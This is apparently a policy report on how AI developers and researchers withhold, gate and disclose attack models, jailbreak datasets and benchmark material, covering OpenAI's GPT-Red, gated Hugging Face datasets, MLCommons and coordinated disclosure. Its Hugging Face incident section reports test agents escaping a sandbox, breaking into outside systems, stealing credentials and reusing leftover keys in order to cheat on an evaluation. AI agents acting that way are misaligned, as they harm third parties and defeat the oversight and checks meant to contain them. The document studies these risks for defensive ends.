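Because the method is public, withholding GPT-Red only helps if others can't reproduce it from the method alone. OpenAI also had a leading model to start from, a group of well-defended models to practise on, the computing power for a major training run, and a large stock of realistic agent tasks built to train its products. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, said that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". He has an interest in saying so, but the resources listed above support his claim.

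A more modest attack model is cheap to train. Padmakumar and colleagues, whose paper appeared in April 2026, trained theirs on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. One pass through the training data took about 15 hours, and the best version took three passes, or about 720 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that comes to about $2,160, excluding failed runs and staff time.

For that money, the attack success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training. On new kinds of goal, which a different set of automatic detectors scored, it rose only from 21% to 29%. The researchers tested the attacks on only two models, both small and open-weight, and each result comes from a single training run. The experiment shows that a small group can train a specialist attacker against weak targets, but it gives no reason to think the same group could match GPT-Red against the best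 commercial models.

GPT-Red's marginal uplift also depends on the target. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. An attacker targeting a poorly defended agent may need only an ordinary commercial model, provided it complies with the request.

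OpenAI's secrecy therefore probably keeps something valuable from criminals and amateurs, but it does much less against rival AI companies, or against a government with the computing power and a strong model of its own. The secrecy will also become less useful over time, because each better open-weight model gives imitators a better starting point.

### A model tuned for misuse

In 2025 OpenAI made another dangerous model and kept it in-house, this time to decide whether to release a safer one, the open-weight model gpt-oss. Anyone would be able to retrain gpt-oss after its release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not have built it.

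OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. After this training, the model scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level, in nearly all of OpenAI's own tests. It did about as well as o3 on average on four biology tests from an outside organisation. It also generally did slightly better in biology than the leading open-weight models of the time, but the researchers had not tuned those models in the same way, so they may have underestimated what those models could do. The hacking training barely helped, and no model they tested, including o3, could get through their simulated computer networks without hints.

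OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviewed the work and agreed that the tuned model had not reached the High level. OpenAI then released the original model and withheld the tuned versions. Wallace and colleagues described their method only in outline, and judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the help it might give attackers.

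Withholding these weights protects less than withholding GPT-Red, because the starting model is public. Removing the refusals is the easier step, and others had already done it to many open-weight models. The specialised training is harder, and an attacker without the tuned weights would have to pay to repeat it. At the assumed chip price, the budget Wallace and colleagues imagined would pay for Padmakumar and colleagues' training run more than 400 times, so well-funded attackers could afford to experiment.

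The two models also differ in how long they stay useful to OpenAI. OpenAI can run GPT-Red against every new product, but the misuse-tuned gpt-oss had served its main purpose once the company decided on the release. A copy stored after that is more useful to a thief than to OpenAI.

### A drug-discovery model in reverse

Hiding the model mattered even less in an older case from chemistry. The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory invited a small US company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a 2021 conference about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company had a model that proposed new molecules and normally penalised those it predicted to be toxic. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors described in 2022 how the company changed the model to favour toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the chosen threshold, including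 known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

Urbina and colleagues withheld details of the approach from the published paper, but the journal's reviewers could see them. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez approved the paper before submission, that the editor and reviewers then removed more than the authors had, and that publication took five months. This review by people outside the company was improvised and began only after the experiment was over.

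Critics thought the alarm excessive. On its title page, *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) refers to the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical weapons when the world already has enough of them. Nobody made or tested the molecules, and Urbina conceded to Chemistry World that some of the predictions would be wrong. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, attributes the hazard to how easily the researchers redirected the model. That hazard doesn't depend on whether any particular molecule is as toxic as predicted.

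That ease also meant that keeping the model secret could achieve little. The software resembled freely available tools, the training data came from a public database, and the run took less than a working day on the company's own server. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* warns that state-level groups may be able to rebuild withheld datasets and models. The most reusable product of the experiment was the idea, and the paper reporting the experiment spread it around the world. Bostrom thought this kind of information hazard could do harm even without details. The paper also alerted people who might do something about the risk. Ekins lists approaches from the White House, the FBI and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but still asks whether the work should have been done.

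### What containment requires

A company that keeps an attack model has to control every copy of it and everything it produces. The weights come first, because a thief could run them anywhere, out of the company's sight. ITPro quotes OpenAI's description of its general security measures, which include access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring, and programmes to detect disloyal insiders. OpenAI was describing its defences against criminal use of its increasingly capable models, so the list is not evidence of how it guards GPT-Red.

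Separating an attack model from products means that customers can't reach it, even through a product that calls it. It also means controlling what passes between the two. Training exposed GPT-5.6 to GPT-Red's attacks but rewarded it for resisting them. Those attacks still form an attack corpus that needs its own protection, even if nobody ever copies GPT-Red.

Access logs should record who used the attack model, against which target and for what purpose. They discourage employees from misusing the model and help investigators afterwards, but they can't stop someone who already has permission to use it. A company can reduce that risk by giving few people access and by letting most of them query the model but not copy its weights.

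Outside testers make it harder to keep an attack model inside the company. OpenAI has used them for its leading models since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The company ran biology tests on the misuse-tuned gpt-oss with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks. Rules for such partners need to cover the transcripts as well as the model. The partners also need enough freedom to report unwelcome results, or their involvement adds little support to the company's own claims.

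Deletion works only if the company finds every copy. Training runs save many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and researchers make further models from them.

These measures can fail through theft, an insider or an accident during testing. Theft of the weights would be the most lasting failure because nobody could undo it. A stolen login does less damage because the company can cancel it, but an intruder could first collect attacks and use them to train another attack model. An insider may already know where the weights are and which actions will set off an alarm. Accidents are also central to the dispute over pathogen research.

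### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a serious accident in the same month that it announced GPT-Red. Its technical report on the accident describes ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the later activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, whose training included persistence and cooperation between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

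Agents got out of the sandbox and onto the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into some of the live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at another service and an application run by a customer of a third company. OpenAI's own research systems were attacked too, but the company found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

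The agents were trying to cheat on the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. OpenAI found that similar cheating had earned rewards during the research model's training and had become more common as training went on.

Staff had earlier warnings. An alert on June 27 led them to the evaluation, and they advised that it did not need to stop. On July 5 they found that agents had taken over an internal service, so they shut it down and made repairs. Testing resumed on July 7, a day before agents reached the internet again. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models only on July 20 and announced its role the next day.

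OpenAI has since narrowed or removed internet access from its research systems, put riskier tests behind several independent barriers, and begun extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI calculates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate comes from reviewing a known incident, which is easier than detecting a new one.

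The damage did not depend on anyone copying the models' weights. Keeping a model secret protects against people who want to use it, but does not limit what the model does during a test. GPT-Red usually has a much narrower job, writing an attack for one permitted place, but it also has tools, and OpenAI has used it against a live system. OpenAI also expects some cheating from it, so automated checks reject attacks that break the rules.

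Two details bear on deletion and storage. By July 23, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights away. It later found one more checkpoint, which was little used, and shut it down on July 29. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found code and access keys that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain control of an internal service. Attack artifacts can therefore cause harm inside the company that made them, even if no outsider ever sees them.

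Part of OpenAI's remedy is to use more attack agents to continually test its research systems for weaknesses. This should help the company find flaws sooner, but it also increases the number of dangerous agents it has to contain.

### What outsiders lose

Even if containment is perfect, only OpenAI can run GPT-Red, so nobody outside the company can repeat OpenAI's comparison of it with human red-teamers or find out which attacks it misses. Companies that build agents on other models can't use GPT-Red to harden those agents, although its attacks might well work on them. OpenAI also sells the model that GPT-Red made more robust, so it benefits commercially from impressive figures.

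The reply is that outsiders can check the most important claim without GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 is a public product that anyone can attack with their own methods. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition, and none succeeded after OpenAI corrected one grading error. Other researchers can run comparable tests. A company can also bring in outsiders under agreed conditions, as OpenAI did with SecureBio in 2025. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, the chance to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings.

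This answers the complaint about checking better than the complaint about defence. Outsiders who attack GPT-5.6 can show that it is weaker than OpenAI believes, but they can't check whether GPT-Red is as strong as OpenAI reports or how well the company guards it. OpenAI also chose which outsiders to involve. The published method helps other large developers train their own attack models for defence, but small companies have to use cheaper, weaker ones.

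OpenAI could run GPT-Red against smaller defenders' systems at their request and report the flaws privately, without sharing the weights. The vending-machine test was close to this, since another company had built the agent. OpenAI would still decide whom to help, and it would learn about weaknesses in products that may compete with its own. An independent body could run such a service more fairly, but it would need access to the attack model, and giving more organisations access increases the risk of a leak.

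## Gated datasets and controlled review of attack material

Gated access falls between keeping attack material in-house, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, and publishing it. In a complete gate, a researcher applies to the holder, giving a name, an employer and a reason for wanting the material. Someone checks the applicant's identity and whether they have a plausible use for the material. The applicant signs an agreement not to misuse it or pass it on, and receives either all of it or the part the project needs. If the applicant breaks the agreement, the holder can refuse later requests, complain to the employer or perhaps sue, but can't get the material back. Real gates often leave out some of these steps.

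### Three datasets on Hugging Face

Access conditions for jailbreak datasets on Hugging Face vary widely. Hollinsworth and colleagues released ClearHarm there in June 2025 and announced no conditions. *JBRL robustness eval*, which contains results from testing chat models with a trained attack model, has a click-through gate. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) ask applicants for *JailbreakQR* to fill in a form.

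| Dataset | Contents | What an applicant provides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm | 179 questions about weapons, with no jailbreaks or answers | Nothing | None announced |
| JBRL robustness eval | Harmful prompts based on the same 179 questions, with successful jailbreak responses | Contact details | Use only to evaluate and improve model safety |
| JailbreakQR | 400 jailbreak prompts with the responses they drew, labelled by degree of success | An institutional e-mail address or an ORCID iD | No commercial use, no spreading of harmful content, no redistribution without permission |

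ClearHarm's open release is easy to defend because its questions are of little use to attackers. Hollinsworth and colleagues made the set because older ones include questions that a model might reasonably answer. In one example, deleting one word turns a harmful request into an acceptable one, so a jailbreak that merely rewords the question can look effective. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to suggest questions with no legitimate use. Many jailbreaks that had seemed very effective on older sets were much less helpful to an attacker on ClearHarm.

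*JBRL robustness eval* also includes answers to those questions, which makes it far more hazardous. Automated judges scored the responses, so some may be useless or wrong, but anyone who logs in and accepts the terms can get them all. The dataset's page showed ten downloads in the previous month.

The *JailbreakQR* form asks for an institutional e-mail address and an ORCID iD, a number that identifies a researcher across publications. Applicants who lack one of these are instructed to write "PLACEHOLDER" in that field, while those with neither are refused and cannot apply again. Anyone can get an ORCID iD for free, so the form keeps out few determined people unless someone also reads the applicant's publication record. The dataset is meant for testing the judges that decide whether a jailbreak has worked, and some of its 400 examples are failed jailbreaks, but its access requirements are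 stricter than those for the weapons answers. Each group of researchers set its own requirements, and their strictness does not correspond to how dangerous the material is.

### Tiered access to DNA-screening data

Data from a red-teaming exercise in biology has much fuller access controls. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023 a team led by Microsoft's Eric Horvitz began testing whether AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software would miss, and found that they could. According to *The Tech* (2025), nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would be toxic. The team worked confidentially with outside partners, including DNA companies, for ten months and made its findings public only after improved screening software was in wide use. Wittmann and colleagues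 published the study in *Science* in October 2025.

The team also had to decide what to print. Its members met with government agencies and biosecurity experts for weeks. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. With gated access, the journal could publish the paper and qualified researchers could get the missing details elsewhere.

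Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement, in which researchers apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, with their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is tiered, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software. Before receiving any of it, approved researchers sign an agreement tailored to their request, with non-disclosure terms. Microsoft does not say what happens to someone who breaks the agreement.

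Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme "in perpetuity". IBBIS can declassify material once the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. When a dataset's authors handle requests themselves, requests may go unanswered if they lose interest or change jobs. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up paper from July 2026, also directs requests for its supplementary data to IBBIS.

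With an outside committee, the researchers who did the study don't choose who may check it. The separation is incomplete, though, because one of the *Science* paper's authors, Tessa Alexanian, is listed by NTI's *AIxBio* as a technical lead at IBBIS, and Microsoft provided the endowment.

Committees can also be too cautious. James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience told the US National Academies that reviewers of an earlier report from the project had widely differing opinions, which reflected their own tolerance for risk. He said the most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. An access committee that requires unanimity could refuse too many requests for the same reason.

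### What the MLCommons benchmark measures

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, controls access to an entire test of AI models. MLCommons is an association of companies and researchers that develops standard AI benchmarks. This benchmark measures how much less safely a model behaves when someone tries to jailbreak it.

MLCommons selected 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven types of harm. It put each request to a model in plain form, then altered it with known jailbreak techniques and asked again. An automated judge marked the responses to both by the same rules. The difference is the resilience gap:

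Resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure in a draft of the benchmark that kept the tested models anonymous. Both halves use the same requests, so the gap separates the effect of the attacks from a model's ordinary failures.

Across eight open-weight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for requests that models refused most reliably in plain form. Unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons capable of mass harm.

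The gap varied widely between models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. MLCommons can't yet explain these negative gaps. Those models may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the altered requests, or answered in a form that the judge couldn't read.

### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

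| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A classification of jailbreak techniques, with average success rates by broad category | The specific attacks, the altered prompts and the code |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | Its component models, their instructions and its decision thresholds |
| Results | Each model's overall grade and gap, and results by type of harm for all models combined | Each model's results by type of harm or category of attack |

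MLCommons lets only authorised auditors and trusted researchers see the withheld material, under controlled conditions. Its policy is to tell developers in general terms how a model failed while protecting the prompts. Developers would want more detail to repair their models, but prompts used for training can't also provide a fair test.

The published success rates could also help an attacker a little, but MLCommons accepted that risk for results averaged across models. Before each decision it assumed that it could never take a publication back, and it asked what the worst realistic harm would be, where it might have asked about the typical harm. For each type of harm it considered:

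- how severe, widespread and reversible the damage could be;
- whether the content has any lawful use;
- whether attackers mainly lack information or mainly lack materials;
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

Weapons were judged especially dangerous because their worst effects are catastrophic and hard to contain, and because the need for specialised knowledge is the main barrier to attackers. MLCommons expects never to publish weapons results in more detail than an average across all models. This prevents attackers from looking up which model most readily helps with weapons, but it also prevents customers from finding out which model to avoid.

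Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because such content has no lawful purpose, but the outcome was different. MLCommons expects to publish results for each model in future versions, because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to this abuse. The decision therefore depended on who could use the results to protect people, as well as on the severity of the harm.

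At a member organisation's suggestion, MLCommons also agreed to publish a model's results for a particular type of harm only with a margin of error. Version 1.0 can't meet this condition, so MLCommons withheld those results for all eleven types. Withholding them protects model developers from unreliable figures as well as the public from attackers. Each model answered only 24 plain requests per type, so one answer moves its rate by more than four percentage points. The 1.56% unsafe rate for violent crime comes from three unsafe responses out of 192 across all eight models.

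### Who checks the benchmark

MLCommons reports one review of its attack code so far, by a member organisation. More people have reviewed its disclosure decisions. Working-group members and outside experts saw preliminary results and the proposed rules, and child-safety experts in Europe and North America reviewed how it handled the child-safety category. MLCommons says that verification should rest on stored evidence and independent review, but it doesn't explain how a researcher can apply for access. Who has access within the association also matters, because two of the eight tested models are Google's and one of the benchmark's authors works at Google DeepMind.

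Two problems in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* show why independent access would be useful. MLCommons calibrated its judge with 859 responses labelled by people, mostly one person working alone. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, and it flagged only 18.65% of those under attack. The labelled responses were perhaps harder to judge than most, but an outsider can't check that without seeing them.

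The second problem, discovered after the tests had been run, was that MLCommons had used one of the eight models to help write one of the attacks. This may have made that model look less resilient than it is. MLCommons disclosed the overlap and calculated that it would not change the model's grade. Nobody outside MLCommons could have found the overlap, because the list of attacks is secret.

### Tests that developers can train on

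Much of this secrecy would make sense even if no criminal wanted the attacks. A developer with a benchmark's prompts can train its model to refuse those specific prompts, which raises the score without making the model much safer. Public prompts can also leak into training data by accident. If a developer has the benchmark's judge, it can build the judge into its product as a filter that removes every response the judge would mark as unsafe.

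Protecting the prompts also limits what MLCommons can test. It left closed models out of version 1.0 partly because their owners could keep the prompts sent to them. The results therefore omit the models that most people use.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well benchmarks guard against this kind of decay. The project, BenchRisk, lists ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users. It gives each a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1, and multiplies the two to get the risk. A benchmark earns points for whatever risk its safeguards remove. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can gradually tune a model to it, and BenchRisk rates the severity of this as 0.8. Restricting how often they can run it cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark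 earns 0.56 points.

McGregor and colleagues rated 26 benchmarks and converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. The highest longevity score was 75, for AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test on which the jailbreak benchmark builds. The private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, scored 52. The other 24 scored 28 or lower, including the red-teaming dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, which scored 5.

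These scores are expert ratings of safeguards, not measurements of how long benchmarks last. BenchRisk gives credit for confidentiality, so confidential benchmarks were bound to score well. It also shares authors with AILuminate, its top scorer, although another benchmark that shares an author with it scored 0. McGregor and colleagues compared their ratings with how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. Models improved most slowly on the private ARC-AGI, but the researchers considered seven cases far too few to support a conclusion. They also accept that confidentiality can make a benchmark less useful to science. JailbreakBench prioritizes reproducibility and requires open release.

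### Replacing tests instead of hiding them

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, propose a way to keep tests fresh without secrecy. Their system, JBDistill, runs existing attack methods on 200 harmful requests and four small open-weight models to produce a large pool of attack prompts. It then selects 500, favouring those that work on the most models. Once developers have had time to train on one set, anyone can produce another by rerunning the process with newer attacks and models.

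The best set of single-message attacks succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten models that were not used to make it, compared with 18.4% for the plain requests. To test whether a replacement would give consistent results, Zhang and colleagues built a second set that excluded every prompt in the first. The two sets differed on which of two models was safer in only 4 of the 45 possible pairs. This is good evidence that the replacement measures much the same thing, but weaker evidence that it would expose a developer that had trained on the first set, because the same attack methods produced both.

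Regeneration addresses training on the test but not misuse. Zhang and colleagues see no significant ethical risk in releasing their code because its attack methods are already public. Yet a random selection from the same pool succeeded only 53.1% of the time, so choosing the prompts well added almost 29 percentage points. An attacker could use the code to choose prompts in the same way. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe criticised the argument that material is harmless if its ingredients are public, and this result illustrates a weakness of that argument.

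A benchmark could combine the two approaches by regularly regenerating its prompts and keeping each set private while it is in use. Its maintainers could then give researchers gated access to retired sets. Some of the retired prompts would still work, particularly against open-weight models, so retirement alone would not make a set safe to publish.

### Where gates fail

Once approved researchers have a copy, access controls can't stop them from sharing it. *JailbreakQR* forbids redistribution without permission, but colleagues could still pass the file to each other undetected. The risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 50 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 39% in the first year and 92% over five years.

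A gate may therefore only delay a leak, and how much the delay helps depends on the material. A jailbreak for a hosted model may stop working within weeks, so even a short delay can be enough. Answers about weapons stay useful after the model is fixed, so the gate around them has to hold for much longer.

A holder could discourage leaks by making small, harmless changes to each recipient's copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the recipient. Microsoft's account of the IBBIS scheme doesn't mention this, and neither do the Hugging Face pages for the two gated datasets. A holder could also let reviewers inspect the material on its own system, and MLCommons suggests secure evidence repositories for this purpose. That prevents most copying, but reviewers who can't take the attacks away may be unable to try them on another model. Both options still depend on the security of whoever stores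 the material. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts both gated datasets, in July 2026.

An impostor can get past an identity check by giving a false name to a click-through gate or registering for an ORCID iD, and a real researcher with an institutional address may still have bad intentions. Stricter affiliation checks shut out independent researchers and the hobbyists who find many jailbreaks. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends stricter access for riskier tools, and its second principle is to balance security with equitable access. By that standard, accepting an ORCID iD in place of an employer is sensible for a low-risk dataset, but permanently refusing someone after one failed application is harder to defend. For the most dangerous material, a holder could ask an unaffiliated applicant for references or published work.

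The holders publish almost no evidence on how well their gates work. Microsoft gives no figures for requests, refusals or breaches at IBBIS, and neither MLCommons nor *JailbreakQR* gives any for its own material. The lack of reported leaks is weak evidence of safety, because a holder that can't trace copies might never learn of a leak. If no refusals are reported, it could mean that a holder approves every applicant or that unaffiliated researchers don't bother to apply. Holders could publish yearly counts of applications, approvals, refusals and known leaks without giving attackers anything useful.

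## What researchers publish, redact and report first

Most researchers who find an attack have no committee or trusted organisation to hold it for them, so they decide themselves what to publish, what to redact and whom to tell first. AI researchers have borrowed from computer security's well-established customs for these decisions, but the customs fit AI imperfectly.

### The case for open release

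In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) make one of the fullest cases for publishing working attacks. They built a public benchmark around an archive of jailbreak prompts, the models' responses and the settings used. They complained that many earlier results were impossible to reproduce because researchers withheld their prompts, kept their code closed or tested commercial models that later changed. Websites that collected jailbreaks had also gone offline. Teams entering an attack in JailbreakBench therefore submit the prompts, and the maintainers may check them by hand for failures that the automated judge scored as successes.

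Chao and colleagues also gave three reasons for thinking the archive would do little harm. The code for most jailbreak methods was already public, most of the information the prompts extracted was available through search engines, and developers could train their models on the prompts.

The argument about public code still holds. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of jailbreak attempts on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using an open-source toolkit. But Shevlane and Dafoe's objection also applies, since each release justified by earlier ones makes the next look harmless. The argument about search engines was more convincing for the models of 2024 than it is for models that can find software flaws unaided. Training on the prompts does help, but only developers need the prompts for that.

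Reproducibility is a stronger argument for publishing attack prompts, although publishing them only partly ensures it. After the release, the success rate of one older attack on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, which Chao and colleagues attribute to safety patches. Anyone who repeats the original test will now get a different result. The archive is most useful to science when the target is an open-weight model, because a downloaded copy never changes, but this also means that a published attack on such a model keeps working.

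Another argument comes from computer security, where engineers distrust "security through obscurity", meaning protection that lasts only while attackers don't know how a system works. On this view, a safeguard that fails once someone reads a paper was already weak, and hiding the paper gives customers false confidence. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument for software, writing that the security community has long considered responsible public disclosure of flaws a net gain for defenders.

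The principle works best for systems whose only secret can be something small and replaceable, such as a password. A language model learns which requests to refuse from examples, and CNAS observes that no model generalises perfectly from its examples. Every model therefore has gaps that somebody could find. If finding one takes skill and money, keeping the known gaps secret gives a developer useful time, but it can't make the model secure.

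Advocates of openness also argue that publicity forces developers to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that when reporting channels fail, some researchers publish to get a quick fix, and others do so for attention or in retaliation. The evidence that publicity works on AI developers is mixed. Chao and colleagues found that a famous jailbreak failed on every request to the GPT models, and guessed that OpenAI had patched it because it was popular. But it also failed on every request to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, so their explanation is uncertain. They had also shown their attacks to leading AI companies before publishing, so the later fall to 5% may be due as much to the private warning as to the publicity.

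### What attack papers release

The eight works in the table below show how much current practice varies. They are not a representative sample, so the table can't show which choices are most common.

| Work | Year | Available to outsiders | Withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoRed* | 2025 | A filtered dataset of adversarial instructions, for those who accept a responsible-use policy | The most sensitive instructions |
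| *JailbreakQR* | 2025 | 400 jailbreak prompts with responses, after an application | Commercial use, and redistribution without permission |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | Code that builds and selects attack prompts | No restriction on the code |
| Wallace and colleagues | 2025 | The original open-weight model and an outline of the method | Weights of the versions tuned for misuse |
| OpenAI on GPT-Red | 2026 | The training method and sample attacks with responses | The attack model |
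| MLCommons | 2026 | Average success rates for broad categories of attack | Specific attacks, altered prompts and code, except for authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
| *David vs. Goliath* | 2026 | The attack model's weights, code, test logs and a benchmark | Prompts that worked on commercial systems |
| *DACE* | 2026 | Training code, the hardened defender model and a sanitised archive of attacks | The attack model's weights; also the full archive, except under a non-misuse agreement |

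The last two make the clearest comparison, because both teams trained attack models by reinforcement learning but treated the weights in opposite ways. *David vs. Goliath* trained a small model to talk an AI agent into misusing its tools. Training took the equivalent of 156 hours on a single A100 chip. The attack model succeeded in 67% of attempts on difficult tasks against the model used in its training, and in 56% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not used in training. It almost always failed against GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku.

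The team announced that it would release this model after contacting the affected developers, but withheld the prompts that had worked on commercial systems. Withholding the prompts protects the developers against simple copying, but the model is more reusable than the prompts, because anyone who has it can use it to write new ones and try them on the same systems.

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other and stored the successful attacks in an archive so the defender could keep training on old ones. They withheld the attacker's weights and removed operational details from the public copy of the archive. Researchers who want the full archive must agree not to misuse it.

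Withholding the attack model's weights is the more cautious choice, but it mainly stops people who lack the skill or equipment to train a model. The paper includes the complete training procedure and settings, and the work ran on one machine with eight A100 chips, so a well-equipped group could probably rebuild the attack model.

### The NeurIPS checklist

*DACE* also includes the checklist that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete for each paper. For many attack papers, this checklist is the closest thing to a formal question about release. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question and add a short justification. Question 11 is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models "that have a high risk for misuse". In its guidelines, NeurIPS gives usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters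 as examples, acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult, and asks only for a good-faith effort.

Yu and colleagues answered "yes", and cited the withheld weights, the sanitised archive and the non-misuse agreement. But teams doing similar work could answer very differently. A team with the release plan of *David vs. Goliath*, which withheld some prompts, could also answer "yes". A team that, like Zhang and colleagues, saw no significant risk in releasing code built from public attack methods could answer "not applicable". The question asks authors to describe their safeguards but sets no minimum standard for them, and it mentions data and models but not attack-generating code.

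Other questions on the checklist favour openness. Authors must explain how others could reproduce their main results and say whether they provide open access to data and code. The conference won't reject a paper merely for leaving out code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Researchers therefore have much less freedom to withhold such a benchmark than a new attack.

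Yu and colleagues also answered "yes" to the question on open access. Their release lets other researchers test how well the defender resists attacks. Without the attacker's weights, it is much harder to check the paper's other main result, that the attacker uses a wider variety of strategies than its rivals.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Coordinated disclosure is the security field's compromise between silence and immediate publication. The finder of a flaw tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or a set period. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports of software flaws and arranged fixes among the affected companies. Its 121-page guide to the process includes advice on what to do when things go wrong, according to HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

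Researchers first send the developer a private report with enough detail to see the problem. For an AI flaw, the developer needs to know the model version, the product through which the finder reached it and sometimes the country. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Developers don't get the facts they need from a short form, but a long one discourages people from reporting.

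The developer then tries to reproduce the flaw. A software bug often causes the same failure every time, but a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, so staff have to repeat the attack and judge the answers. CNAS proposes that US agencies also try variants of each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models.

A severity grade comes next and helps the developer decide how quickly to act. The developer then prepares a fix. A software patch can remove a flaw completely, whereas a new classifier or further training usually makes an attack less likely to succeed. If a fix blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and closes the account.

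During the embargo, the finder keeps the flaw from the public while the developer works on a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a norm of a few months, during which the finder could still tell other affected companies privately. The process ends with publication, which in software usually includes a public notice, credit for the finder and an identifying number that lets users check whether they have installed the fix.

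### Where the process fits AI badly

Disclosure is simplest when one company is responsible for the flaw and can fix it. But a jailbreak may work on models from many companies, and a flaw in one model can recur in every product built on it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a conscientious researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations and could need a day or more to fill in their forms. Telling more organisations also makes a leak more likely. If the researcher waits for every company to finish its fix, the embargo lasts until the slowest one is done.

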